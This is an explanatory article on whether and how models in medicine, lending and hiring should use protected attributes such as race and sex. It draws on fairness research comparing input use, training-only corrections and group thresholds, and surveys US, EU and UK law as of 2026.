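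About 60% of Black patients' episodes ended in premature discontinuation, compared with 53% of White patients' episodes. With race as an input, the gap in false positives was much wider than this difference. The likely reason is that the model separates patients poorly, so many estimates fall close to the cut-off, and a modest adjustment for race pushes many people over it.

How much this harms Black patients depends on what a clinic does with the flag. It might lead to unnecessary monitoring and a reputation for being unreliable, or to reminder calls and extra counselling. With race as an input, the model also flagged a larger share of the Black patients who did drop out than of the White patients who did, by about 25 percentage points. Leaving race out may remove some of these correct flags along with the false ones.

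The last row of the table best answers the objection. Removing race still left a gap of 17 points, because other features acted as proxies. Reweighing the training records, which requires knowing the patients' race, almost eliminated the gap. It also raised the false positive rate for White patients by about 5 points, so part of the improvement came from treating them worse.

Leaving out age to protect older patients would have worked for one of the two outcomes that Wang and colleagues studied and failed for the other. It raised the false positive rate of logistic regression among patients over 55 from 49% to 57% for premature discontinuation, but cut it from 49% to 25% for staying in treatment for more than 180 days.

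Results for Alzheimer's disease also favour leaving race out. In *Investigating Trustworthiness of Nonparametric Deep Survival Models for Alzheimer's Disease Progression Analysis*, Thrasher, Kotlowski and colleagues (2026) trained five neural network models to predict when a patient would be diagnosed. They tested how often each model correctly picked which of two patients would be diagnosed first, then compared the scores across racial groups. With race as an input, the largest difference between groups was 15 to 19 points, depending on the model.

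Without race as an input, the difference shrank to between 9 and 12 points in four of the five models, and overall accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly. The difference hardly changed in the fifth. But the researchers trained each model only three times, and the differences varied by about 3 to 5 points from run to run. Two of the four reductions were about 8 points, which is convincing, but the other two were about 4 and could be noise. Alzheimer's diagnoses are also uncertain during a patient's lifetime, so some of the disparity may come from the diagnoses and not the models. The study did not test whether using race to correct the models would have worked better than removing it.

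Training on a protected attribute can also improve a model's overall accuracy while reducing its accuracy for some groups. Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (*When Personalization Harms Performance*, 2022) added age and sex to a model that screens for sleep apnoea. The error rate across 1,152 patients fell from 20.4% to 19.4%, and for women under 30 it fell by 11 percentage points. But it rose from 19.3% to 21.9% for women over 60 and from 23.9% to 26.7% for men under 30.

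They use an invented example of 101 people to explain how this can happen. All 25 young men and all 25 older women have a disease, while the 24 young women and 27 older men are healthy. A model without age or sex predicts that everyone is healthy and makes 50 errors. The developer then adds age and sex to a simple model that gives a fixed number of points for being young and a fixed number for being female. The points for being young must be enough on their own to flag the young men, and the points for being female must be enough to flag the older women. Young women get both, so the model flags all 24 of them. Errors fall from 50 to 24, but the people now misclassified are the young women, whom the first model classified correctly.

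A more flexible model could treat young women separately if it had enough data on them. The developer could also use the original model for that group alone, though this requires knowing each patient's age and sex at the time of the decision.

Suriyakumar and colleagues propose a test for this kind of harm. Let R_g be the error rate in group g, h₀ the model without group attributes, and h_g the model with them when it receives the group's true label. Using the attributes is fair to the group if

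R_g(h_g) ≤ R_g(h₀) and R_g(h_g) ≤ R_g(h_g′) for every other group g′

The first condition requires that members of a group get predictions at least as good as they would if they didn't disclose their group. The second requires that the predictions be at least as good as if they claimed to belong to another group. If either condition fails, people disclose personal information and get a worse prediction in return. To run the test, a developer needs to train only one extra model, without the attributes.

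Cornelis and colleagues prove that adding a personal attribute to a model can make its decisions harder to explain, even when every group's accuracy stays the same. A doctor may then find it harder to tell when to overrule the model, and a test based on error rates would not detect the problem.

The test is also unreliable for small groups. The apnoea data included 49 men under 30, so the rise of 2.8 points in their error rate amounts to one or two people. Adding more attributes divides the patients into smaller groups still. Developers need a rule for cases where the data show neither a clear benefit nor a clear harm. Suriyakumar and colleagues suggest that some tasks call for a new model once there is significant evidence of harm, while others should require significant evidence of a benefit before developers use the attribute. With a group of 49, developers would usually keep the attribute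 under the first rule and leave it out under the second.

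## Can a model train on the attribute but ignore it when deciding?

Using a protected attribute only in training, as in the bank's model with a fairness penalty, looks like a compromise. Developers use the attribute to reduce a disparity, but the finished model decides without it.

Lipton and colleagues argue that the compromise has hidden drawbacks. Legal considerations aside, they say, a developer who wants equal approval rates would do better to openly set a separate threshold for each group. A model without access to the group has to rely on other features correlated with it, which makes its decisions worse and stranger.

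### Why separate thresholds are the most accurate

Suppose the bank knows the true chance s(x, a) that an applicant with features x in group a will repay. With no fairness requirement, the most accurate rule approves everyone whose chance is at least 50%. If the bank must also approve the same share of each group, Lipton and colleagues prove that the most accurate rule is

approve if s(x, a) ≥ tₐ

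where the threshold tₐ depends only on the group.

This is because any other rule approves somebody while refusing a more reliable applicant from the same group. Suppose it approves an applicant with a 45% chance of repaying and refuses one with a 55% chance. The bank can expect 0.45 + 0.45 = 0.9 correct decisions on these two. If it swaps them, it can expect 0.55 + 0.55 = 1.1. The swap leaves the group's approval rate unchanged, so it doesn't affect parity. The same argument works if the bank tolerates a gap of a fixed size or can make only a fixed number of loans.

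A rule that is blind to group cannot beat the best rule available to a bank that knows everyone's group, because that bank could always choose to ignore group. If both rules approve the same share of each group, they are equally accurate only when they make the same decisions.

That does happen. In the earlier savings example, the fairness penalty and the separate thresholds led to exactly the same approvals.

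### How other features stand in for the group

When the permitted features reveal the group completely, so that a = g(x) for some function g, any rule f(x, a) that uses the group can be rewritten as f(x, g(x)), which does not take the group as an input. If everyone in group A lived in postcode P and everyone in group B lived elsewhere, one threshold for postcode P and another for everywhere else would set a separate threshold for each group. The postcode rule would have no treatment disparity in the formal sense, but it would give every applicant the same decision as the equivalent group rule. Lipton and colleagues think such a rule deserves as much legal suspicion as one that uses the group directly, though they accept that features are unlikely to reveal the group completely in practice.

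More often, the features reveal the group only partly. Hou and Zhang (2024), in *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification*, work out the most accurate blind rule for this case. For statistical parity, it replaces the 50% cut-off with

t(x) = 1/2 + (λ/2) × (r(x) − p) / (p(1 − p))

Here r(x) is the chance that somebody with features x belongs to group A, p is group A's share of all applicants, and λ sets the strength of the correction.

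In the bank's data, p is 1/2, and r(x) is 0.8 in postcode P and 0.2 elsewhere. Any λ between about 0.07 and 0.23 equalises the approval rates. With λ = 0.1, the cut-off is 56% in P and 44% elsewhere, so the bank approves savers in both areas, whose estimates are 64% in P and 46% elsewhere.

So the best blind rule gives each postcode its own threshold. One in five people in P belongs to group B, and they face P's higher threshold too. If the bank had applicants with estimates closer to the cut-offs, it would refuse a member of group B in P with an estimate of 55% and approve one elsewhere with an estimate of 45%.

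*The cost of fairness in classification*, by Menon and Williamson (2017), found that the best fair rule uses thresholds that vary from person to person. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) extends the result to several protected attributes, with each person's threshold shifting by a weighted sum of their probabilities of belonging to the various groups.

These results describe ideal rules, which a real training program might not find. Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022), in *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, trained neural networks to label photographs of celebrities, for example as "attractive" or "smiling", with a penalty for unequal rates between groups. They tried 72 combinations of label and protected attribute, with 12 settings of the penalty for each. In 71 of the 72, the protected attribute tended to be easier to recover from the networks'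 internal states when the penalty was stronger. In one case, they could recover gender with 98% accuracy.

They then built a copy of the network that explicitly added a guess at the person's gender to its score. For the label "attractive", the copy matched the fairest networks' decisions about as closely as a retrained network would. When they switched each person's guessed gender, up to 30% of the copy's decisions changed, compared with about 7% when they retrained the network from a different random start. For "smiling", where the penalty had reduced the gap only slightly, few decisions changed, and they could not tell whether the network treated men and women differently.

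Gender is usually obvious from a photograph, so photographs encode it almost completely. Loan records can reveal much less about it. Lohaus and colleagues limit their conclusion to some methods on some datasets.

Train-only use also gives developers a bad incentive. A feature that predicts the group but not repayment is useless to an ordinary model, but it helps a model trained under a parity constraint. Lipton and colleagues point out that developers could therefore improve their results by collecting more of these proxies.

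### Hair length and graduate admissions

To show who gains and loses, Lipton and colleagues simulated 2,000 job applicants. Past hiring depended only on work experience, and an applicant with about 10 years had an even chance of being hired. Women averaged 5 years and men 11, so the employer had hired far more men. The data also recorded hair length, which had not affected hiring but was longer on average for women.

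They then trained a model with a standard train-only method. The model nearly equalised the hiring rates, but it did so by giving credit for long hair. As a result, several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience lost jobs they would have got under the old system, and several long-haired men with too little experience gained jobs.

In the simulation, hair length averaged 17.5 for women and 7.8 for men, while men averaged about 6 more years of experience. A model that adds up experience and hair length can give men and women the same average score only by counting each unit of hair length as about 6/9.7 ≈ 0.6 years of experience. A woman with 12 years of experience and a hair length of 5 then scores about 15, while a man with 8 years and a hair length of 15 scores about 17.

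Removing hair length from the data would not solve the problem, because with experience as the only feature, any cut-off that hires some people and rejects others favours men. Separate cut-offs for women and men would let the employer hire the most experienced of each, but the employer would have to know whether each applicant was a woman or a man.

Employers are unlikely to record hair length, so Lipton and colleagues ran a similar test on about 9,000 real applications to a master's programme in computer science. The university had admitted men and women at nearly equal rates, so the researchers added discrimination by changing the label of 25% of the admitted women to "rejected". The features other than gender predicted it only weakly. Given one random woman and one random man, a model could pick out the woman 59% of the time.

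The train-only method changed 43 applicants in the test data from admitted to rejected. The correction was supposed to help women, but five of the 43 were women, all with features more typical of male applicants. Separate thresholds for men and women can avoid such cases entirely, because the university can lower the admission threshold for women without raising it for any of them.

Thresholds also allowed more parity. Without a correction, the lower of the two admission rates was 71.4% of the higher. The train-only method could raise this to at most 77.6%. At the same accuracy, thresholds raised it to 78.3%, only slightly more, but they could raise it to about 100% if the university accepted a loss of less than 1% in accuracy.

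Lipton and colleagues repeated the comparison on five public datasets. Two of them show how much the results varied. The figures compare the groups' rates of positive predictions, with 100% meaning equal rates:

| Prediction and groups | No correction | Train-only method | Separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income over $50,000, by gender | 31% | 29% | 53% |
| Customer leaves a company, by marital status | 49% | 84% | 100% |

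In each row, the thresholds and the train-only method have the same accuracy, 0.85 for income and 0.79 for customers. The train-only method made income predictions slightly less equal. This is a failure of that particular algorithm, which relies on an approximation and does not guarantee a good result. The customer data are a fairer test of the general idea. On those data, train-only use closed most of the gap and lowered accuracy by one percentage point.

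### When changing the order within a group is justified

The hair-length model changed the order of people within each group, ranking some less experienced women above more experienced ones. Divol and Gaucher (2024) later showed, in *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, that this problem is not limited to one algorithm. They studied models that give a score, such as a predicted salary, and must produce the same distribution of scores in both groups. They proved that a blind model cannot do this without changing the original order within a group, as long as the original score distributions differed between the groups and nobody's group can be determined with certainty from their features.

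A blind model gives the same score to everyone with the same features. If it also kept the original order of scores, it could only relabel the scale both groups share, for instance by turning every 60 into a 55, and this cannot make two different distributions of scores equal. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) treats blind and group-aware models within one framework and again finds that the best blind predictor under exact parity implicitly infers the group.

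This result applies to the full range of scores, but not necessarily to decisions at one cut-off. The bank's model with the penalty equalised approval rates and still kept everyone in the original order.

The original order is also not always worth keeping. Before the correction, the bank's model ranked savers in P above savers elsewhere only because more of group A lived in P. Within each group, the loan officers had approved savers at the same rate in both postcodes. Giving all savers the same estimate would change the original order and make it more accurate within each group.

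According to *Reranking individuals* (Goethals, Favier and Calders, 2024), if past decisions were biased against a whole group but left its members in the right order, separate thresholds can undo the bias and there is no reason to reorder anybody. For example, if employers paid every woman 10% less than an equally educated man, the best-educated women would still be the best-paid women. Reordering makes sense only if the bias affected some members of a group more than others.

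Such uneven bias is plausible, and it offers a partial defence of train-only use. Suppose the managers in the simulation had marked down people with long hair because they associated it with women. Women with short hair would have escaped the bias, and a model that gave credit for long hair would help the people who had been marked down. Separate thresholds for men and women would treat all the women alike. However, a parity penalty only measures the gap between groups, so the developer would need other evidence that the bias worked this way.

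Goethals and colleagues also measured how much common bias-reduction methods change the way a model ranks people. One method trained an income-prediction model on census data against a second model that predicted people's gender. This reversed the order of about 11% of pairs of women. The method may not have caused all of these reversals, because retraining a network usually changes the ranking somewhat anyway.

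The new order was slightly better. The chance that the model ranked a randomly chosen high-earning woman above a randomly chosen woman with a lower income rose from 81% to 83%. Another method, which tries to remove information about gender from the data before training, produced an order among women that was almost unrelated to the original and no better than chance. Developers therefore need to check the effect of each method on their own data.

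### How much accuracy does blindness cost?

Lipton and colleagues' theorems assume that the bank knows everyone's true chance of repaying. A real bank has to estimate it, and if it has few records from one group, its threshold for that group may be badly wrong. The theorems apply to equal approval rates and equal false positive rates, but Lipton and colleagues say they do not directly apply to equal opportunity.

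Hou and Zhang fill part of this gap. They show that the most accurate rule under an equal opportunity limit also uses a threshold for each group when the group is known, and a threshold based on the likely group when it is not. They then calculated the lowest possible error rates for simulated data:

| Largest equal opportunity gap allowed | Group known when deciding | Group unknown when deciding |
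|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 15.5% | 21.7% |
| 8 points | 16.1% | 26.3% |

Tightening the limit from 20 points to 8 lowers accuracy by 0.6 points if the model has access to each person's group and by 4.6 points if it does not. Without that access, the model can only estimate who belongs to which group, so it has to make large changes to everyone's threshold, and some of those changes affect the wrong people.

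On real data, a model can ignore the protected attribute when deciding and lose almost no accuracy. Hou and Zhang used 48,842 census records to predict whether people earned more than $50,000, with gender as the protected attribute. Under a fairness limit of 4 points, models that used gender when deciding and models that did not both had an error rate of 15.1%. Loosening the limit hardly changed either error rate, so enforcing fairness barely reduced accuracy in this dataset for either kind of model. A loss of accuracy has been proved possible in theory, but a developer cannot assume it will be large in practice.

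Fazelpour and Lipton's *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) criticises fairness methods that aim to close a gap regardless of its cause. In the hair-length simulation, the employer cannot learn why women had less experience from either separate thresholds or train-only use. If other firms had refused to hire them, the employer might do more good by offering training or reconsidering how much experience the job needs.

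### The case for train-only use

The best argument for train-only use is that applicants with identical features get the same decision. With group thresholds, a refused applicant may be able to point to an accepted applicant with the same features and say that only their group made the difference.

A single rule for everyone may also be easier to justify legally. US law prohibits using different cut-off scores by race or sex on employment-related tests, even for affirmative action. But Lohaus and colleagues argue that fair networks like those they studied probably break the same prohibition, because they behave like systems that guess a person's group and adjust the cut-off.

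A bank that cannot find out new applicants' groups also has a practical reason to use a train-only correction. It can't apply group thresholds, however accurate they would be, so its only alternative is no correction.

Developers do not even have to retrain the whole model. Ţifrea, Lahoti and colleagues (2024), in *FRAPPÉ*, leave the original model as it is and add a small correction to its score:

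corrected score(x) = original score(x) + T(x)

They use the protected attribute to train T, but T needs only the permitted features. They prove that the method is equivalent to training a new model with a fairness penalty for a family of simple models that includes linear and logistic regression. In tests with more complex models, it balanced fairness and error about as well as full retraining. The method works for statistical parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds. But T can close a gap only by using the permitted features, so it may favour and penalise the same people as any other train-only method.

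Before using such a correction, developers can check whom it would hurt. They can run the model with and without it on test records and count the members of the disadvantaged group who go from approved to refused. Lipton and colleagues found the five women in the admissions data this way. The check requires the protected attribute for the people in the test records, but not for new applicants.

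## What does the law allow?

The most accurate way to use a protected attribute may be illegal. The law varies by country and by the kind of decision. The rules on credit in the United States and on bias correction in the European Union both changed in July 2026. The table shows what the law allows for race as of December 2026.

| | Input | Training | Adjusting outputs | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
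| US credit | No | No clear permission | No | Yes, but most lenders can't freely ask for the data |
| US employment | No | Disputed | No separate cut-offs | Yes |
| European Union | Generally no | Only if strictly necessary to correct bias | Separate cut-offs generally no | Only if strictly necessary |
| United Kingdom | Generally no | Unclear | Generally no, except to break ties in hiring | Yes |

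### Credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 originally prohibited lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. Congress added race, religion, national origin, age and a few other grounds in 1976. The detailed rules are in Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, took over in 2011.

The official commentary, most recently revised in CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), lets a credit scoring system use age, provided it does not count old age against anybody. It allows no other protected attribute as a variable, so a bank could not base lending decisions on Coots and colleagues' model that used estimates of race and gender, even though that model was calibrated for every group.

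Regulation B also limits what lenders may ask. Mortgage lenders must record applicants' race and sex so that regulators can monitor the lenders. For most other credit, according to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a bank regulator, lenders may not ask about race, colour, religion, national origin or sex unless an exception applies. The Federal Reserve Board, which wrote the rules at the time, kept this ban in 2003 but created an exception for self-tests, in which a lender checks its own compliance. The lender must tell applicants why it is asking and that they don't have to answer, and it may not use the answers to judge their creditworthiness.

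Andrus and Villeneuve point out that the law in many fields prohibits asking people for their protected attributes but not using those attributes to look for discrimination. Many lenders estimate race from surnames and addresses instead of asking. Andrus and Villeneuve add that an audit also carries a legal risk, because a company that finds discrimination and has no plan to fix it may become liable.

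Regulation B has no specific provision on training with a fairness penalty. Answers from a self-test probably cannot be used for this. A lender could use mortgage records or estimates of race, but it would still have to show that choosing a model for its effect on racial groups is not itself discrimination. That has become harder to argue since 2025.

### The end of the effects test

From 1977 until July 2026, Regulation B recognised an "effects test", another name for disparate impact. A lender could break the law unintentionally if its neutral policy hurt one group more than another, unless the policy met a legitimate business need that the lender could not meet in a less harmful way. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (Fagan, 2025) quotes the regulation's example of a minimum income for an overdraft. The minimum might exclude more women and minority applicants, but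 it was probably lawful if income predicted repayment. The test gave lenders a legal reason to look for less discriminatory alternatives, meaning models that serve the same purpose about as well with a smaller disparity.

In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". That November, the CFPB proposed removing the effects test. It received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the proposal unchanged in April 2026. The rule took effect on 21 July.

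The legal dispute is mostly about how the statutes are worded. The Supreme Court has accepted disparate impact claims under laws that mention results, such as the Fair Housing Act, which bans conduct that would "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race. The credit act prohibits only discrimination "on the basis of" race and other listed grounds, and the CFPB takes this to mean only intentional discrimination.

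Opponents point to a 1976 Senate report, which said that courts could look at the effects of a lender's practices and should use employment cases as a guide. They add that the Supreme Court accepted disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act's section on property transactions, which also does not mention results. The CFPB answers that this section contains an exemption for appraisers that would be pointless if the law covered only intent, and that the credit act has no similar exemption.

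The distinction is reasonable, but it means the CFPB is setting aside fairly direct evidence of what Congress wanted. The Supreme Court has never decided the question for credit. Two appeals courts have accepted such claims, though neither analysed the statute's wording.

The new commentary also creates a problem for train-only use. It still prohibits neutral criteria that serve as proxies if a lender designs or applies them "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" based on protected characteristics. Suppose a bank trains its model with a parity penalty, and the model then scores applicants from postcodes where group B lives more favourably. A rejected applicant could argue that the bank is using postcode as a proxy to advantage group B. The bank could reply that it only removed an advantage that postcode had unfairly given group A. The commentary does not settle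 this, but the CFPB is unlikely to side with the bank, because one of its stated reasons for proposing the rule was concern that disparate-impact liability leads lenders to consider protected attributes when they develop their policies.

Lenders have also lost a more open way to help a disadvantaged group. Under the old rule, a bank could set up a special purpose credit programme for people who would probably not get loans on its usual terms, and limit it to one race or sex. For-profit lenders can no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible for these programmes.

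Lenders have to follow the new rule for now, but two lawsuits could reverse these changes. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued in Washington in May 2026. They did not ask the judge to suspend the rule during the case, and Consumer Finance Monitor reports that the two sides will file written arguments until January 2027. The National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers filed the second suit in October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

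The Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing disparate impact claims, according to *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026). But mortgage lenders can still face such claims under the Fair Housing Act, and state laws continue to apply to other loans.

### The Apple Card complaint

In November 2019, the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that his Apple Card credit limit was 20 times that of his wife, Jamie. The couple filed joint tax returns, and she had the higher credit score. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak then reported that his limit was ten times his wife's, although they shared their accounts. Goldman Sachs, which issued the card, replied that it did not know applicants' sex or marital status when it made its decisions.

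The New York State Department of Financial Services investigated using data on nearly 400,000 applicants from the state, and published its report in March 2021. It found no unlawful discrimination against women, either intentional or through disparate impact. The bank could explain the credit limits of those who had complained by differences in their credit histories. The department noted that spouses who share finances often expect the same credit limit, but someone who is only an authorised user of a partner's card does not build the same credit history as the partner. It did criticise the bank's customer service and lack of transparency.

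The bank had answered only half of the accusation, because its model could still have given women lower limits through other features. To rule that out, the department had to compare results for women and men. Card issuers generally may not ask applicants their sex, so such comparisons usually rely on estimating it, for instance from first names.

The finding also does not show that the model judged women as accurately as it could have. If married women have thin credit histories because the family's accounts are in their husbands' names, a model may overestimate their risk without breaking the law. Coots and colleagues found that their blind model of personal loans overestimated women's risk. To find out whether the Apple Card's model made the same mistake, somebody would have to compare its predictions with actual repayments for each sex.

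Under the new Regulation B, a federal examiner who received the same complaint could find a violation only if the bank had discriminated intentionally. A large gap between women and men might be evidence of intent, but that gap alone would no longer require the bank to justify its model.

### State and city rules on testing

An executive order cannot repeal state law, and several states and cities have their own rules on disparate impact or bias testing. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in 2023, prohibits employers from using automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them within the past year. The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. If the 20 loan applicants in the earlier example had been applying for jobs, the ratio for group 0 would be

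(4/8) / (8/12) = 0.75

The employer has to publish a summary of the results, but the law sets no minimum ratio and does not require the employer to correct a gap. The city's guidance does not let auditors use inferred race or sex, so an employer whose applicants decline to state theirs may have little data to test.

A 2021 Colorado law requires insurers to check whether their algorithms and outside data sources discriminate unfairly. In 2023, the state's insurance regulator proposed that life insurers fill in missing data on race for these tests by estimating it from customers' names and addresses.

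State officials can also require testing through individual cases. In July 2025, Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan company. The state's attorney general alleged that Earnest's underwriting model disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants, partly by using the average default rate at an applicant's college. The company agreed to test its models for fair lending problems.

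### Hiring and the firefighters' exam

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination in employment. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court held that it covers disparate impact. The company required a high school diploma and test scores for its better jobs. These requirements excluded most Black workers, and the company could not show that either was related to doing the work. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, so the executive order cannot remove it. Under the order, the federal agency responsible for Title VII began closing complaints based only on disparate impact in September 2025, but workers can still sue.

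The 1991 law also prohibits employers from adjusting scores, using different cut-offs or otherwise altering the results of employment-related tests on the basis of race or sex. Congress was reacting to "race norming", the US Employment Service's practice in the 1980s of reporting job seekers' test results as percentiles within their own racial group. This has much the same effect as setting a separate threshold for each group. Separate thresholds, which Lipton and colleagues proved to be the most accurate way to equalise selection rates, are therefore the method that US employers are most clearly barred from using.

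The law on training is less clear. The main precedent is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven gave firefighters a promotion exam and found that it could promote no Black candidates to the vacant posts. It threw out the results, partly because it feared a disparate impact lawsuit. The firefighters who would have been promoted, nearly all of them white, sued. The Supreme Court held that the city had discriminated by race, because it acted on the racial breakdown of the results without a "strong basis in evidence" that keeping the results would make it liable.

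But the Court also said that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of all races have a fair opportunity. Developers who train a model on old records with a fairness penalty, before anyone has applied, can argue that they are designing a test, since no applicant yet has a score to lose. Developers who see actual applicants' scores and then replace the model because of the racial breakdown are much closer to New Haven's position.

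The comparison is imperfect because a parity penalty directly targets a numerical result, while a city that rewrites a confusing question does not know exactly how many Black and white candidates will pass as a result. An employer that uses a strict penalty may therefore have a weaker legal position than one that uses race to find and remove a biased feature, such as the supervisors' ratings in Kim's example. A careful audit would help either employer because it could provide the strong evidence of liability that New Haven lacked.

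### Training with race after *Students for Fair Admissions*

In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court ruled against the use of race in admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. The Court found that their programmes had no measurable goals or end point, used race as a negative for some applicants, and involved racial stereotypes. The ruling applies the Constitution, which binds public bodies, and Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers organisations that receive federal money. It does not directly govern a private bank or employer, though courts may borrow its reasoning.

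A fairness penalty would avoid some of these faults. Its goal is measurable, and developers could remove it when the gap closes. But aiming for equal approval rates resembles racial balancing, which the Court has long rejected. And if a lender can make only a fixed number of loans, approving more people from one group means refusing more from another.

Leaving race out of the finished model may not make it lawful, because the Court warned that "what cannot be done directly cannot be done indirectly." Fagan takes this to mean that a college cannot use neutral features as a cover for selecting by race, although it may still use features such as family income that happen to correlate with race. The two uses are hard to distinguish when developers know the correlations and have chosen the features' weights with race in mind.

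One later case favours train-only use. A school board in Virginia dropped the entrance exam for a selective high school and reserved places for the best pupils from each middle school, partly to make the school more diverse. Asian American pupils' share of offers fell from 73% to 54%. A federal appeals court upheld the policy in 2023, and the Supreme Court declined to review the decision. Like a developer who adds a penalty, the board changed a rule that applied to everyone in the same way. However, a penalty is calculated using individual people's race in the training data, whereas the board set its rule without using individual pupils' race.

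Legal scholars disagreed about race-aware training before the ruling, and Fagan lists several of their positions. Kim argues that some ways of removing bias from a model are not discrimination and therefore need no special justification. Jason Bent thinks race-aware methods must meet the usual legal tests for affirmative action. Daniel Ho and Alice Xiang warn that these methods necessarily consider race and may conflict with affirmative action law. Sandra Mayson notes that using race in a model may count as intentional discrimination.

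Kim's argument is strongest when developers use race to correct a known error, because they can then defend the new model as more accurate for everybody. It is weaker when their only aim is parity. The *Harvard* ruling has made Bent's argument much harder to sustain, since few affirmative action programmes are likely to pass the tests the Court applied.

Fagan proposes to judge models by their "proxy power", roughly how much of their predictive ability comes from features standing in for a protected attribute. He argues that if two models are equally accurate, the law should prefer the one with less proxy power. In his example, a bank predicts default from changes of surname and the number of joint accounts. Once a statistician adds marital status to the model, both features stop predicting anything, so they were only proxies for divorce.

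Fagan's test would catch many unfair models, but it could also count against a fairness correction that works through proxies, as the hair-length model did. It could therefore favour a model with a larger gap between groups.

### The European Union

European organisations need a legal basis for handling protected attributes and must also obey equality law when using them. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing "special categories" of data, including racial or ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. Sex and age are not on the list, so a bank can audit its loans by sex under the ordinary data protection rules.

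Race is harder to use because EU law restricts it as sensitive data. The ban has an exception for explicit consent, but people who refuse will be missing from the audit, and loan applicants may not feel free to refuse. Estimating race can avoid the problem in the US but not in the EU, where the Court of Justice held in 2022 that the ban also covers data that reveal a sensitive characteristic indirectly. In that case, the name of a spouse or partner could reveal a person's sexual orientation.

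Another exception covers a substantial public interest set out in law. Article 10(5) of the AI Act of 2024 used this exception to let providers, the organisations that develop AI systems, process special categories of data to find and correct bias. The permission covered only high-risk systems, which include most systems for hiring and credit scoring.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, deleted Article 10(5) in July 2026 and moved the permission to a new Article 4a. The processing must be strictly necessary, and the provider has to meet all six of the original conditions:

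- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough to find and correct the bias.
- The provider limits reuse of the data by technical means and applies state-of-the-art security and privacy protection, including pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes).
- Only authorised people bound by confidentiality can see the data, and the provider controls and documents their access.
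- No other party receives the data or gets access to them.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- The provider's records explain why the processing was strictly necessary and why other data would not do.

The Omnibus widened the permission to include deployers of high-risk systems (the organisations that use them) and providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models, under the same conditions. For these groups, the bias must be likely to affect health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. The regulation gives the example of tools that assess applications for public permits.

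The European Commission had proposed this extension, and the EU's data protection authorities asked it to keep the strict necessity test, as the National Law Review reports. According to Mondaq, the final political agreement restored that test. The extension permits bias correction but does not require it. The duties on providers of high-risk systems, which include looking for bias, will now start in 2027 and 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Providers can already use the permission to prepare for those duties.

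Article 4a covers correcting bias as well as detecting it, so it can apply to a fairness penalty in training. It fits group thresholds poorly, because a bank would need to know each new applicant's race indefinitely, but the article requires the bank to delete the data once it has corrected the bias. The ban on sharing makes it difficult to send the data to an outside auditor. That ban and the requirement for state-of-the-art privacy protection give European developers a legal reason to consider attribute-concealing methods, which compute with protected attributes while hiding individual values.

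Article 4a lifts only the ban on handling the data. Treating people differently by race or sex is still direct discrimination under EU equality law, with narrow exceptions for positive action. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), the Court of Justice rejected a Swedish rule that gave university posts to women who were less qualified than male candidates, as long as the difference was not too great. A lower hiring threshold for women would probably fail for the same reason. The court also restricted the use of sex as an input in *Test-Achats* (2011), when it struck down an exemption that had let insurers charge men and women different prices if statistics supported the difference.

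### The United Kingdom

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Omnibus does not apply there. British organisations can rely on a condition in the Data Protection Act 2018 that allows them to process data on race, religion, health or sexual orientation to monitor equality of opportunity or treatment. The condition clearly covers an audit but not decisions about a particular person, so a bank cannot use it to apply a different threshold to each racial group. Training falls between the two, since developers use people's data to change a model but not to make decisions about those people.

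The Equality Act 2010 prohibits direct discrimination and unjustified indirect discrimination, the British counterpart of disparate impact. An employer may prefer a candidate from a disadvantaged or under-represented group only when the candidates are equally qualified, and may not have a policy of always doing so. A hiring model that automatically added points for women would break this rule even if the points only decided ties.

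## Can a fairness score reveal a person's protected attribute?

Many US lenders deal with the legal limits on using race by letting only a compliance team see protected attributes. Developers can at most send this team fairness queries, which are requests for group-level results such as a model's statistical parity gap. Hamman and colleagues proved that developers can work out individuals' protected attributes from the answers, even though no answer mentions an individual.

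### How lenders separate developers from the data

Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026), in *The Fair Lending Model*, interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors in US finance. Many described a "first line" that builds models and a "second line" that tests them, and said only the second line could see demographic data. One engineer explained that nobody wanted race to end up in a model. According to Weber, Botros and colleagues (2020), in *Black Loans Matter*, this separation is also meant to stop developers from gaming the fairness tests.

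Firms differ in how much they tell developers about test results. At one firm, developers whose model failed a test had to change it without seeing the analysis or knowing what to fix. Another gives its developers an automatic tool that estimates a model's bias without showing anyone's race. These interviews took place before the effects test ended in July 2026, so some lenders may test less now.

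Weber and colleagues note that outside mortgage lending, compliance teams often have only estimates of race. *Wasserstein-based fairness interpretability framework for machine learning models* (2020) describes compliance offices that keep these estimates from the rest of the business.

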